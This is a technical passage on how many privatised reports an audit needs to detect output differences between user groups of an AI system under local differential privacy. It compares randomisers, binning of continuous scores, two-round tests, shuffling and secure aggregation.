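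Mun and colleagues also proved that generalised randomised response fails on some gaps that unary encoding can detect. When the gap shrinks at the optimal rate as k and n₁ grow, the same statistic computed from generalised randomised response eventually does no better than raising alarms at random with probability α. Kent and colleagues cite one-sample results in which the detectable L1 gap grows as k^(5/4) with this randomiser, compared with the optimal k^(3/4). The number of reports needed therefore grows as k^(5/2) rather than k^(3/2).

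The normal approximation shows where the ranking changes. For roughly equally likely categories, the two randomisers need about the same number of reports when

k ≈ e^(3ε/2) + e^(ε/2) + 2.

Generalised randomised response needs fewer reports than unary encoding up to about 8 categories at ε = 1 and about 25 at ε = 2. Above those thresholds, unary encoding needs fewer, which agrees with the simulations. At ε = 1, generalised randomised response needs nearly 4 times as many reports as unary encoding for 40 categories, and about 35 times as many for 400. For the assistant with three outcomes and an L2 gap of 0.075, generalised randomised response needs about 9,000 reports per group at ε = 1, compared with about 16,000 for unary encoding.

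Another option is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution to each entry of the row. Lam-Weil and colleagues used this method in their one-sample test, and Mun and colleagues proved that it achieves the same rate as unary encoding. In the simulations, though, it had less power than unary encoding, as did a version with whole-number noise. Mun and colleagues attribute this partly to occasional extreme values, which can't occur when every entry is zero or one. Laplace noise also adds more variance, 8/ε² per entry, while the random flips of unary encoding, after correcting for the shrinkage, add about 4/ε² when ε is small. This difference alone means that Laplace noise can require about twice as many phones, even though the two methods have the same rate.

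The choice of statistic has a smaller effect. Mun and colleagues combined unary encoding with a chi-square statistic, which gives more weight to differences in rare categories, and calibrated the test by permutation. It performed about as well as U in most settings and slightly better in some. U did better when the groups followed slightly different power laws, so that the difference lay mainly in common categories. This advantage faded as ε fell, because strong noise makes every entry vary by nearly the same amount, so the chi-square statistic weights them almost equally.

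### What changes when ε is above 1

The theory is least informative at larger values of ε. Kent and colleagues' theorems cover only ε up to 1. Mun and colleagues' theorem allows any ε, but its upper and lower bounds depend on ε differently. The upper bound contains ε, while the lower bound, taken from Lam-Weil and colleagues, contains e^(2ε) − e^(−2ε). For small ε this expression is close to 4ε, so it differs from ε only by a constant factor. But raising ε from 1 to 4 reduces the upper bound by a factor of 16 and the privacy term in the lower bound by a factor of about 170,000. The number of reports needed could lie anywhere between the two bounds, though it can't be less than the number needed without privacy.

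Lam-Weil and colleagues argue that the mismatch doesn't matter in practice because a meaningful guarantee requires a small ε. That is a reasonable position on privacy, but a developer who has chosen ε = 4 still has no useful bound.

The upper bound also overstates how many reports the methods themselves need when ε is large. In the proof for unary encoding, the noise term in the number of reports then falls roughly as e^(−ε/2), but Mun and colleagues replace it with the simpler 1/ε² at the end. For 100 categories and an evenly spread L1 gap of 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 23,000 reports per group at ε = 8, while extrapolating from ε = 1 with the 1/ε² rule gives about 48,000.

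The ranking of the randomisers also changes. At ε = 4, generalised randomised response needs fewer reports than unary encoding up to about 410 categories, so it is the better choice for most audits. With 100 categories it needs about 64,000 reports per group, compared with 150,000 for unary encoding. At ε = 8 it needs about 8,300, slightly more than the 7,800 needed without privacy. Mun and colleagues recommend unary encoding for large k, but their simulations of these settings stop at ε = 2.

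Even weak privacy can increase the number of reports needed. In Mun and colleagues' theorem, the private L2 rate falls to the non-private one when ε reaches about k^(1/4), which is 3.2 for 100 categories. Yet in the table, unary encoding at ε = 4 needs 19 times as many reports as a test on exact data. The theorem compares worst cases, and without privacy the worst case for L2 is a distribution concentrated on a few categories. When outputs are spread evenly, the same L2 gap becomes easier to detect with exact data as k grows but harder with private reports, as Lam-Weil and colleagues point out. For a uniform distribution, their bounds put the transition at about √k, or ε = 10 for 100 categories.

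A developer working at such values of ε can estimate the required number of reports better by simulation than from the rates. Mun and colleagues have released a Python package, privateAB, that implements their tests and the alternatives they compared. The developer would choose a plausible distribution of outputs and the smallest gap worth detecting, generate randomised reports for both groups, and increase n₁ until the test detects the gap in 80% of runs. The required number depends on how the gap is distributed over the categories, so it's worth running the simulation both with an evenly spread gap and with one confined to a few categories.

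## What if the output is a continuous score?

Many outputs are numbers. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive a reply is from 0 to 1, a model may attach a confidence to its answer, and every response has a latency, the time it takes to arrive. An embedding, which represents the meaning of a text, is a list of hundreds of numbers. A test that compares the groups' averages misses any difference that doesn't change those averages. To compare whole distributions, the developer can divide the scale into bins and treat each bin as a category, but every extra bin adds privacy noise.

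### What smoothness means

The theory describes each group's scores by a density, a curve for which the area under any interval is the probability that a score falls there. If each output is d scores between 0 and 1, the density is a function on the d-dimensional unit cube. The L1 gap is now the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities, and the L2 gap is the square root of the integral of the squared difference. On this cube, the L1 gap is never larger than the L2 gap.

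Without further assumptions, no test can guarantee detection, because the two densities could differ by a ripple so fine that any practical set of bins averages it away. The theorems therefore assume that the difference is smooth, with a number s describing how smooth it is. The sources define s in three ways.

- Hölder smoothness limits how fast the curve can change at any point. With s = 1 its slope is bounded. A value below 1 allows sharper changes, and s = 2 also limits how fast the slope itself changes.
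- Besov smoothness limits the total size of the fluctuations at each scale, so the curve can be rougher in some places than in others.
- Sobolev smoothness writes the curve as a sum of sine and cosine waves and requires the rapid waves to be weak. The larger s is, the weaker they must be.

Mun and colleagues use the first two definitions, and Kent and colleagues use the third.

### The binning test

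The test of Mun and colleagues has three steps.

1. The developer cuts each axis into κ equal intervals, which divides the cube into κ^d boxes.
2. Each phone finds the box that contains its output and randomises the box number, for instance with unary encoding.
3. The developer applies the categorical test to the reports, with k = κ^d categories and a permutation threshold.

For example, suppose an assistant's confidence scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first group. The second group gets slightly more scores near both ends and fewer in the middle, with density 1 + 0.14 cos(2πx). The average is 0.5 in both groups, and the L2 gap is 0.1. With four bins, the second group's shares are 27.25%, 22.75%, 22.75% and 27.25%, compared with 25% each in the first. With two bins, both groups have 50% of their scores in each bin, so no number of reports would reveal the difference.

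The next table gives the number of reports per group needed for 80% power at a 5% significance level. It uses the approximation from the previous section, with the chi-square correction and unary encoding.

| Bins | No privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,700 | 49,000 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 102,000 |
| 16 | 3,800 | 250,000 |
| 32 | 5,000 | 640,000 |

Going from 4 bins to 32 multiplies the number of users needed by 13 at ε = 1, but by less than 2 without privacy. With four bins, generalised randomised response does better than unary encoding and needs about 30,000 reports.

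### Balancing lost detail against noise

Using more boxes reduces how much of the gap averaging can hide, but it adds noise. The best number of boxes balances these two effects. Averaging within boxes can hide a part of the gap of order κ^(−s). With k categories, noise limits the smallest detectable L2 gap to order k^(1/4)/√(n₁ε²), as the previous section explained. Binning also shrinks the gap, because each box holds only a small probability. An L2 gap of ρ between the densities becomes a gap of about ρ/κ^(d/2) between the lists of box probabilities. Lam-Weil and colleagues use the same conversion in reverse, treating a list of k probabilities as a density that is flat within each of k intervals.

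Putting these together with k = κ^d, the noise hides density gaps smaller than about κ^(3d/4)/√(n₁ε²). Setting this equal to κ^(−s) gives

κ ≈ (n₁ε²)^(2/(4s+3d)),

and the smallest detectable gap is then

ρ ≈ (n₁ε²)^(−2s/(4s+3d)).

Mun and colleagues proved that no test under rules fixed in advance can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when ε is small. Without privacy, the rate is n₁^(−2s/(4s+d)). Local privacy replaces the dimension d with 3d in this exponent because even boxes that are nearly always empty add the full amount of noise.

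Solving for the number of reports gives n₁ ≈ ρ^(−(4s+3d)/(2s))/ε² with local privacy and n₁ ≈ ρ^(−(4s+d)/(2s)) without it. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 and ε = 1 give the following results.

| Scores per output (d) | Smoothness (s) | No privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 2 | 180 | 560 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,200 | 3.2 million |
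| 3 | 2 | 560 | 18,000 |

At s = 1, halving the gap ρ multiplies the number of private reports needed by 11 when the output is one score and by about 90 when it is three scores, compared with 4 for a fixed set of categories. Halving ε still multiplies the number by 4. For very smooth differences, the exponent of ρ approaches −2, the same as for a yes/no outcome.

As with categories, the constants missing from the rate are large. In the confidence example, the rate gives 3,200 reports, but the test with four bins needs 49,000. The formula for κ has the same weakness. For 49,000 reports, ε = 1 and s = 1, it gives 21 bins. That would be a poor choice for this gap, because the formula is designed for the hardest difference that the smoothness assumption allows, and the difference in the example is a single broad wave. Mun and colleagues found four bins per axis reasonable in most of their simulations.

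### When the smoothness is unknown

The formula for κ depends on s, which a developer rarely knows. Mun and colleagues' adaptive test therefore runs a separate test at each of several resolutions (2, 4, 8 bins and so on) and raises an alarm if any of those tests does. With N resolutions, each test runs at level α/N, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α. Each phone sends N reports, one per resolution, each with privacy parameter ε/N so that the total stays at ε.

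Dividing ε among several reports from each user greatly increases the number of users needed. With a million reports per group, ε = 1 and one score, their formula gives eight resolutions. Each report then has ε = 1/8, which is about equivalent to cutting the sample to 1/64 of its size. Kent and colleagues instead divide the users among the tests, so each of eight tests uses an eighth of the sample at the full ε. In the confidence example, eight tests on separate users would need at most about 590,000 reports per group, while collecting eight reports from every user would need up to about 4.6 million users. A developer who chose four bins at the start would need 49,000.

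In the theorems, not knowing s reduces the effective sample size by a logarithmic factor. The adaptive test of Mun and colleagues behaves as if the sample were smaller by a factor of (log n₁)² log log n₁. Splitting the users reduces the main part of this factor to a single logarithm. Both teams leave open whether a better method exists. Lam-Weil and colleagues note that without privacy, the effective sample shrinks only by a factor of √(log log n), about 1.6 for a million users. Kim shows that under central privacy, too, adaptation introduces only an iterated logarithm, and only in the part of the rate that doesn't involve privacy. A trusted party that holds the raw scores can bin them at every resolution, whereas a phone has to use part of its privacy budget for each one.

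### Waves in place of bins

Kent and colleagues avoid bins. Each phone evaluates a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at its score, randomises the resulting list of values and sends it. If the two groups have the same density, the average value of every wave is the same in both. The developer therefore compares the averages using the same kind of statistic as in the categorical test, and again sets the threshold by permutation. As with bins, too few waves miss fine differences, and each extra one adds noise. The detectable gap has the same rate as with binning, up to logarithmic factors, and the rate is the same for L1 and L2 gaps.

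Their simulations compare a uniform distribution with three others, which they call beta, triangular and cosine, using 500 reports per group and ε between 0.5 and 4. The competing method adds Laplace noise to each score, then applies a kernel test, a standard non-private method that compares the similarity of scores within and between groups. The wave test had more power for the triangular and cosine distributions, and the kernel test had more for the beta. Kent and colleagues suggest this is because Laplace noise blurs the density, hiding rapid variations, while the beta distribution differs from the uniform mainly through slow ones. The wave test did relatively better at smaller ε, where privacy is stronger. At large ε it is at a disadvantage because its randomiser adds some noise even when ε is unlimited.

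The test's power depended heavily on the number of waves. In one experiment, the groups differed only by a cosine with two full cycles, the fourth wave in the list. The test had no power with fewer than four waves, and each wave beyond the fourth reduced its power. The number of waves mattered less for an interactive version of the test.

The wave test also can't distinguish a score of exactly 0 from a score of exactly 1. Every wave has the same value at both, so phones with either score send reports with the same distribution. If 10% of one group scored exactly 0, 10% of the other scored exactly 1, and the rest were alike, the test would miss the difference. This doesn't matter in theory, because under a smooth density a score of exactly 0 or 1 has probability zero. With real scores, the developer can avoid the problem by rescaling them to lie between, say, 0.1 and 0.9.

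Mun and colleagues simulated the binning test with three, four and five scores per output. Each score followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups' means differed by 1 on every score. They divided each score into four bins, which gives 64, 256 and 1,024 boxes, and tested up to 10,000, 25,000 and 80,000 reports per group respectively. Unary encoding had the highest power, as it did with large numbers of categories.

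A difference of one standard deviation on every score is very large. A developer who knew the difference took this form could have each phone report only whether the first score is above zero. That is true for 69% of one group and 31% of the other, so at ε = 1 about 120 reports per group would be enough. The simulations need large samples because they test for differences of every kind.

### Spikes and rounding

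Real scores often violate the smoothness assumption. The permutation test still controls false alarms, as Mun and colleagues note, so most of the problems below affect only power.

Classifiers often return exactly 0 or 1 for many inputs. A distribution with such a spike has no density, so the rates don't apply. The binning test still works, and it easily detects a difference in spikes that shifts probability from one bin to another. It can't detect a shift within a bin. Suppose 60% of one group's toxicity scores are exactly 0 and another 10% lie between 0 and 0.25, while in the other group the shares are 55% and 15%. The first of four bins holds 70% of the scores in both groups, so the test misses the difference.

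Giving exact zeros and exact ones their own categories fixes this and adds only two to k. If each phone reported only whether its score was exactly 0, about 7,300 reports per group would be enough to detect this gap at ε = 1.

Rounding does little harm as long as the bins are wider than the rounding step. Scores in steps of 0.1 can take only 11 values, so using more than 11 bins would add noise and no information. A larger risk is that phones in the two groups run software versions that round differently. The recorded scores then have different distributions even if the system treats the groups alike, and the test may raise a false alarm. Having every phone round to the same step before binning removes the difference only if the phones still have the unrounded scores.

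### Scores without natural bounds

Latency has no upper limit, and a few responses take far longer than the rest, so most equal-width bins cover only rare, slow responses. Suppose the first group's latencies follow a log-normal distribution with a median of one second and 5% above 5.2 seconds, and every response in the second group takes 10% longer. Four equal-width bins between 0 and 60 seconds would put more than 99.5% of both groups into the first bin. Even with a yes/no report on whether the response took more than 15 seconds, detecting the difference would require about 12 million reports per group at ε = 1.

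Quantile bins solve this problem. The developer takes public data or the results of internal tests, finds the three latencies that divide them into quarters, and sends these cut-offs to every phone. If the cut-offs match the first group's quartiles, the four bins hold about 22%, 24%, 26% and 28% of the second group's latencies. The test needs about 31,000 reports per group with generalised randomised response, but only about 12,700 if each phone is asked just whether the latency was above the median. Cut-offs from unrepresentative data reduce power but leave the false-alarm rate unchanged.

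Mun and colleagues use a related method for their normally distributed scores. They map each score to a value between 0 and 1 with the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then use equal bins. This method depends on the units, because nearly every latency in milliseconds would map to almost exactly 1. The developer would first have to rescale the latencies with typical values from public data. The transformation also changes the meaning of an L2 gap. Kim points out that the L1 gap stays the same under any one-to-one transformation, so it is better for stating results about latency, which one team might record in seconds and another on a logarithmic scale.

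*Goodness-of-fit testing for Hölder continuous densities under local differential privacy* (Dubois, Berrett and Butucea, 2021) instead handles the tail separately, using a bounded range that contains most of the distribution. Half of the users send noisy reports about where in this range their value lies. The other half each send one randomised bit recording whether their value lies outside it. The test raises an alarm if either half shows a large enough difference.

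For a range of length |B|, the detectable L1 gap is of order

|B|^((3s+3)/(4s+3)) · (n₁ε²)^(−2s/(4s+3)).

At s = 1, doubling the length of the range multiplies the number of reports by 8. Dubois and colleagues show that this is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for several distributions, including heavy-tailed ones such as the Cauchy and the Pareto. Their result covers comparing reports of a single score with a known distribution, for s at most 1. For two unknown groups, a developer could apply a permutation test to each half at level α/2. This would control false alarms, but their theorem wouldn't guarantee the test's power. Kent and colleagues' finding that L1 and L2 gaps have the same rate relies on bounded scores, and they leave the unbounded case open.

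### Gaps inside a bin or in a rare tail

Binning can only make a gap smaller, and a difference entirely inside one bin disappears. This matters most near a cut-off that has consequences. If a platform hides replies with a toxicity score above 0.9, a bin from 0.75 to 1 would combine hidden replies with visible ones. The developer should place a bin edge at 0.9, even if this makes the bins unequal.

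The opposite mistake is to record only whether a score exceeds the cut-off. In *Federated Measurement of Demographic Disparities from Quantile Sketches*, Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) warn that this can hide shifts in the distribution. In their method, each institution, such as a hospital or a court, sends a list of quantiles of its scores for each group. The error from using k quantiles is at most of order 1/k. In experiments on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, a few dozen quantiles were enough to recover the overall disparity.

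Using a few dozen bins would require many more locally private reports. In Charpentier and colleagues' method, each institution sees its own raw scores and there is no formal privacy guarantee, so a finer summary has almost no downside. They also measure disparity with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The categorical test doesn't account for the order of the bins, so a shift from 0.24 to 0.26 across a bin edge counts the same as a shift of the same probability from the first bin to the last.

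Gaps in a rare tail are harder to detect. Suppose 0.1% of replies to one group and 0.2% of replies to the other have a toxicity score above 0.9. Quantile bins would merge these replies with the rest of the top quarter. A separate category, or a tail bit like that of Dubois and colleagues, would count them separately, but at ε = 1 detecting the gap would still take the 14.5 million reports per group calculated earlier for a rare yes/no outcome. For summaries based on quantiles, Charpentier and colleagues suggest leaving out the extreme quantiles where the density may approach zero. This makes the estimate more stable but can also remove the part of the distribution where the gap lies.

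### Embeddings

For embeddings, the binning test is unusable without a drastic reduction in dimension. Even with ten dimensions, s = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the rate implies that the test needs about 10 million users without privacy and 10¹⁷ reports at ε = 1. Four bins per axis would produce about a million boxes, nearly all of them empty. With unary encoding, each phone would send a row of a million entries, and random flips would turn about 400,000 of them into ones. The test would still control false alarms, but it would have almost no power. Mun and colleagues identify empty boxes as a weakness of equal-sized bins in high dimensions and leave bins that adapt to the data for future work.

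The practical solution is for the phone to simplify the embedding before randomising it. The phone could compute one or two scores, such as the similarity between the reply and a reference text, or assign the embedding to one of a few dozen clusters that the developer learned from public text. The clusters are ordinary categories, so the sample sizes in the previous section apply to them.

Any difference that the reduction removes can't be recovered later, because the phone never reports it. A developer who wants to examine several scores has to split either the users or ε among them. With m scores, splitting the users equally multiplies the required number of users by m, while splitting a small ε equally multiplies it by about m².

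## Can adaptive questions or a trusted intermediary lower the number?

When outputs fall into many categories, most of the noise in the reports comes from entries that carry little information about the gap. The developer can avoid some of this noise by asking better questions, without weakening the local privacy guarantee. For an L1 gap of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 categories, with ε = 1, this reduces the number of reports needed per group from about 3.1 million to about 740,000. If users also trust someone to mix, add up or store their data, between 8,000 and 40,000 are enough.

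### A test in two rounds

The interactive test of Kent and colleagues splits each group's users into two halves and questions them one after the other.

1. Each phone in the first half reports its category with unary encoding.
2. The developer uses these reports to estimate how much more common each category is in the first group than in the second. This gives a list of k estimated differences, some positive and some negative.
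3. The developer sends the list to the phones in the second half. Each phone looks up the entry for its own category and cuts it off at τ or −τ, where τ = 1/(ε√m) and m is the number of phones in each half of the smaller group. Call the result x.
4. The phone sends "plus" with probability ½(1 + rx/τ) and "minus" otherwise, where r is again (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, the probability of "plus" lies between 27% and 73%.
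5. The developer compares the share of "plus" reports in the two groups and sets the alarm threshold by permuting the labels of the second half.

Suppose the first round suggests that an assistant recommends product 17 more often to the first group. In the second round, phones that received this recommendation are more likely to send a "plus". If the suggestion is right, the first group contains more of these phones and sends more pluses.

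Every phone sends one report and uses the full ε for it. The list doesn't weaken anyone's privacy, because the developer computes it from reports that are already randomised. The permutation test stays valid because all phones in the second half follow the same rule. A misleading list can reduce the test's power but can't cause extra false alarms.

The second round is less noisy because each phone sends one value instead of k. Under fixed rules, noise from all k entries gives the statistic U a standard deviation proportional to √k/n₁. In the second round, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard deviation of order 1/(n₁ε²), regardless of k, and its expected value is still proportional to the squared L2 gap. The smallest detectable L2 gap is therefore of order 1/√(n₁ε²), and the smallest detectable L1 gap is of order √k/√(n₁ε²).

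Kent and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1, no interactive test can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors in α and β. These factors are also smaller than under fixed rules. At α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the factor in the upper bound is about 4.7, compared with 21 under fixed rules.

Solving the L1 rate for the number of reports gives k/(ε²ρ²). For k = 100 categories, an L1 gap of ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 10,000 reports, compared with 100,000 under fixed rules.

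For continuous outputs, the detectable gap becomes (n₁ε²)^(−2s/(4s+2d)), with 2d in place of 3d. At s = 1, ε = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the rate gives 1,000 reports instead of 3,200 for a single score, and 100,000 instead of 3.2 million for three scores. The test is more complicated. One part uses the first round to find the wave whose average seems to differ most between the groups, then asks the remaining phones about that wave alone. This part can fail when the gap is close to the detection limit, so Kent and colleagues combine it with a series of tests that use different cut-offs.

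### How much the second round saves

These rates again omit the constants, which a normal approximation gives for a gap spread evenly over many categories. At ε = 1, the approximation has three components.

- The first-round estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.8/√m, while τ is only 1/√m. The phones therefore cut off most of the estimates, and the expected value of the final statistic is about 0.28 times the squared L2 gap.
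- The random answers in the second round give the statistic a standard deviation of about 3.1/m.
- Errors in the first-round list add a further standard deviation of about 0.9 times the L2 gap, divided by √m.

A test at the 5% level with 80% power needs m to be about 37 divided by the squared L2 gap. In the example, the squared gap is 0.0001, so each half needs about 370,000 phones and each group about 740,000. The second round therefore reduces the number of phones needed by a factor of about 4, less than the factor of 10 expected from the rates alone.

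The first-round estimates are poor even at this size. Each has a standard deviation of 0.0046, while the true differences are 0.001, so the list has the right sign for only about 59% of the categories. The test works because the second round averages over many of these weakly informative signs. In effect, a rough estimate from the first-round data replaces the developer's guess about which categories are more common in each group.

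Kent and colleagues ran simulations with 250 reports per group and ε = 2. When the gap was spread evenly across the categories, the interactive test with 32 categories had about the same power as the fixed-rule test with 16. When one category gained probability at the expense of all the others, the interactive test's power hardly depended on the number of categories. Changing τ by a constant factor also made little difference. This fits the approximation, since the phones cut off most of the estimates anyway and a smaller τ shrinks the signal and the noise together.

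The two-round idea for categories comes from *Locally private non-asymptotic testing of discrete distributions is faster using interactive mechanisms* (Berrett and Butucea, 2020), which compares one unknown distribution with a known one and finds the same improvement in the rates. The paper also mentions an earlier result by Joseph and colleagues that one round is optimal if each hypothesis is a convex set, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The alternative in an audit isn't convex, because a gap that favours one group and its mirror image average out to no gap. A second round helps the developer find out which of the many possible gaps is present, though for a single refusal rate there is almost nothing to find out.

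### Shared randomness in a single round

The developer can also remove a factor of √k without a second round. *Inference under Information Constraints III* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which all phones receive the same random seed and use it to pick the same random subset of the categories, including each category with probability one half. Each phone then sends one randomised bit indicating whether its own category is in the subset. The developer compares the two groups' shares of "yes" reports, as it would for a refusal rate.

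Acharya and co-authors first described a mechanism of this kind in *Test without Trust* (2018), again for comparing an unknown distribution with a known one. In *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023), Canonne and Sun proved that, with shared randomness, two groups also need on the order of k/(ε²ρ²) reports each. Shared randomness therefore achieves the same L1 rate as a second round. Acharya and co-authors cite proofs that interaction can't improve on this rate when one distribution is known.

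The subset has to be random because any fixed subset misses the gaps that cancel out inside it. To detect every such gap without shared randomness, Acharya and colleagues divide the phones among at least k carefully chosen subsets, which leaves few phones for each. A random subset is unlikely to miss a given gap completely, but usually shows only a small part of it. In the example with 100 categories, the groups' shares in the subset typically differ by about half a percentage point.

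An unlucky draw can still hide most of the gap. In the example, Acharya and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a 1/228 chance of a difference of at least 0.35 points. The actual chance is much higher, about 48%, but that leaves a 52% chance of a smaller difference. With one subset for everyone, the developer would need about 5.5 million reports per group for 80% power, more than with unary encoding. Dividing the users among six independently drawn subsets and combining the results reduces this to about 1.7 million.

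The next table gives the approximate number of reports per group for an evenly spread L1 gap of 0.1 at ε = 1.

| Categories | Unary encoding, fixed rules | Six shared random subsets | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 820,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3.1 million | 1.7 million | 740,000 |
| 400 | 23 million | 7.0 million | 3.0 million |

Neither method helps when there are only a few categories. For the assistant with three outcomes and an L2 gap of 0.075, two rounds would take at least 13,000 reports per group, compared with about 9,000 for generalised randomised response in one round.

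Shared randomness is easy to arrange, since the developer can send the seed with the question. It doesn't weaken privacy, because the guarantee holds even if everyone knows the seed. But a developer who wanted to pass an audit could try many seeds and choose one that hides the gap, so in an external audit someone else should draw the seed.

### What a second round costs in practice

A second round makes the audit slower and more complicated, because the developer has to wait for the first reports, compute the list, send it to the phones and collect more reports. According to *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018), deployed systems with local privacy at the time used very few rounds, usually just one. The test of Kent and colleagues needs only two batches, whereas the general definition of interactive collection allows each user's rule to depend on every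 earlier report.

Phones that are offline when the list goes out can't take part in the second round. The developer can replace them, because nobody has to take part in both rounds. But if the phones that respond quickly belong to unusual users, the result describes those users and not the whole group.

An update to the AI system between the rounds is a bigger problem, because the list is based on differences in the old version. If the update removed those differences and created others, the second round has little power to detect the new ones. If it reversed them, the first group sends fewer pluses than the second, and a test that checks only whether the first group sends more will miss the gap, however large. A two-sided test would detect the reversal but needs slightly more reports. The developer can also keep the system unchanged until both rounds are complete, or use shared random subsets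 to finish in one round.

### Shuffled reports

The methods so far require users to trust only the software on their own phones. In the shuffle model, users also trust a shuffler, a service that removes the senders' identities and passes on all the messages in random order. Canonne and Lyu (2021), in *Uniformity Testing in the Shuffle Model*, explain that the privacy requirement applies to the shuffled messages as a whole, not to each phone's message. Each phone can add much less noise because the noise from other phones also hides its data.

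In one such method, each phone sends its true category and a random number of false ones, so the count the developer receives for each category is too high by a random amount. The method satisfies a slightly weaker guarantee called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, in which changing one user's data changes the probability of any set of results by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small amount δ.

Canonne and Sun showed that two-sample testing with shuffled reports takes, up to constants and a logarithmic factor in δ, the larger of

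√k/ρ² and k^(3/4)/(ερ)

reports from each group. For 100 categories, an L1 gap of 0.1 and ε = 1, these terms are 1,000 and about 320. The larger one doesn't contain ε and is the same as without privacy. Whether a better method exists is an open question. Shared randomness can reduce the second term when k is large, by merging the categories at random into fewer groups.

Canonne and Lyu use a lemma that requires about 1,600 false messages per category when δ is one in a million. The normal approximation then gives about 39,000 phones per group, each sending four false messages on average, compared with 7,800 phones without privacy. The lemma is conservative, so a more exact calculation of the privacy guarantee would allow less noise and fewer phones.

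An audit needs either a separate shuffler for each group, as Canonne and Sun point out, or a group label on every message. Without one of these, the shuffler would mix the groups that the developer wants to compare.

Users have to trust that the shuffler doesn't pass on who sent what. If it did, the developer would know that a phone's true category is one of about five. The privacy guarantee also depends on other phones adding their share of the noise. *Connecting Robust Shuffle Privacy and Pan-Privacy* (2020) shows that if only a fraction γ of the phones follow the protocol, the protection weakens and δ rises to roughly δ^γ. If half of them follow it, a δ of one in a million becomes one in a thousand.

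Phones can keep some protection against a dishonest shuffler by weakly randomising their reports, with a large ε, before sending them. Shuffling then strengthens the guarantee. Canonne and Lyu obtained the same rate this way for comparing reports with a uniform distribution. Canonne and Sun couldn't extend the approach to comparing two groups with unknown distributions, because their local test performs poorly at large ε.

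### Secure sums, trusted hardware and a trusted data holder

With secure aggregation, each phone masks its row of zeros and ones by adding random numbers that cancel when the server adds up all the rows. The server can recover only the total for each category. Before masking its row, each phone adds a small share of the noise needed to make the totals differentially private.

The phones can choose their shares so that each total contains noise from a two-sided geometric distribution, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. At ε = 1, the variance of this noise is about 8 per category, regardless of the number of users. In the example with 100 categories, each category has about 80 users in each group, so chance variation between users is far larger than the noise. Under the normal approximation, detection requires about 8,600 users per group, 10% more than without privacy.

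Users have to trust the cryptographic protocol and rely on enough other phones to add their noise. If some phones drop out, the total contains too little noise, so the others must add extra in advance. The developer also can't run the exact permutation test, because there are no individual reports to shuffle. The threshold has to come from simulations based on the pooled totals, so the false-alarm rate is only approximately α.

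Under central privacy, the trusted party can run the permutation test on the raw records. Kim uses a statistic that changes by at most four when one record changes, so adding noise with a scale of 8/ε is enough for privacy. The statistic's chance variation grows with the square root of the number of records, so the privacy noise has little effect in a large audit.

The known rate reflects this. *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021) proves that a central test of an L1 gap ρ takes, up to a constant,

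√k/ρ² + k^(2/3)/ρ^(4/3) + √k/(ρ√ε) + k^(1/3)/(ρ^(4/3)ε^(2/3)) + 1/(ρε)

records from each group. The first two terms are the non-private rate. In the example they are 1,000 and about 460, while the three privacy terms are 100, 100 and 10. Even at ε = 0.1, the largest privacy term is only about 460. Under local privacy, the same change in ε multiplies the number of reports by 100.

The same pattern holds for continuous outputs. With three scores per output, s = 1, ε = 1 and an L1 gap of 0.1, the largest term in Kim's rate is the non-private one. It comes to about 3,200 records, compared with 100,000 reports for the two-round local test.

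Local privacy increases the number of reports needed even for much easier problems, such as deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (2018) shows that, for this task at small ε, local privacy always increases the order of the sample size, while central privacy sometimes leaves it unchanged.

Trusted hardware can take the place of a trusted organisation. Phones send encrypted records to an isolated part of a server's processor, which decrypts them, runs a program that outsiders can verify, and releases only the noisy result. The test is the same as under central privacy and needs the same number of records. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and information could still leak through side channels such as the time a computation takes.

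The table compares the arrangements for 100 categories, an evenly spread L1 gap of 0.1 and ε = 1.

| Arrangement | Reports per group | Whom users must trust, besides their own phone |
|---|---|---|
| Local, one round | 3.1 million | Nobody |
| Local, shared random subsets | 1.7 million | Nobody |
| Local, two rounds | 740,000 | Nobody |
| Shuffled reports | 39,000 | The shuffler and most other phones |
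| Secure sum with distributed noise | 8,600 | The protocol and most other phones |
| Trusted hardware | 7,800 to 8,600 | The chip's manufacturer and the program |
| Central privacy | 7,800 to 8,600 | The organisation that holds the records |

A secure sum reduces the number of reports needed even more when the outcome is rare. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 14.5 million local reports per group at ε = 1. With a secure sum, the noise in each group's total has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 refusals, and about 25,000 users per group are enough.

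## What if group membership is also hidden, or one group is small?

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which group each phone belongs to. This may be acceptable for language, which a request often reveals anyway. But race, health and religion are usually more sensitive than whether an assistant refused a request. Without privacy protection, members of stigmatised groups are more likely to give a false answer about their group, which would distort the audit. The phone can randomise the group label too, but the audit then needs many more reports, especially when one group is small.

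### Randomising the label separately

The simplest method applies randomised response twice, once to the group label with parameter ε_g and once to the outcome with parameter ε_v. The combined report satisfies LDP with ε = ε_g + ε_v.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and have refusal rates p₁ and p₂. Each phone keeps its true label with probability a = e^(ε_g)/(1 + e^(ε_g)). Among phones that report the first group's label, a share a really belong to that group, so their true refusal rate is ap₁ + (1 − a)p₂. For the second label it is (1 − a)p₁ + ap₂. The difference is

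(2a − 1)(p₁ − p₂) = r_g(p₁ − p₂),

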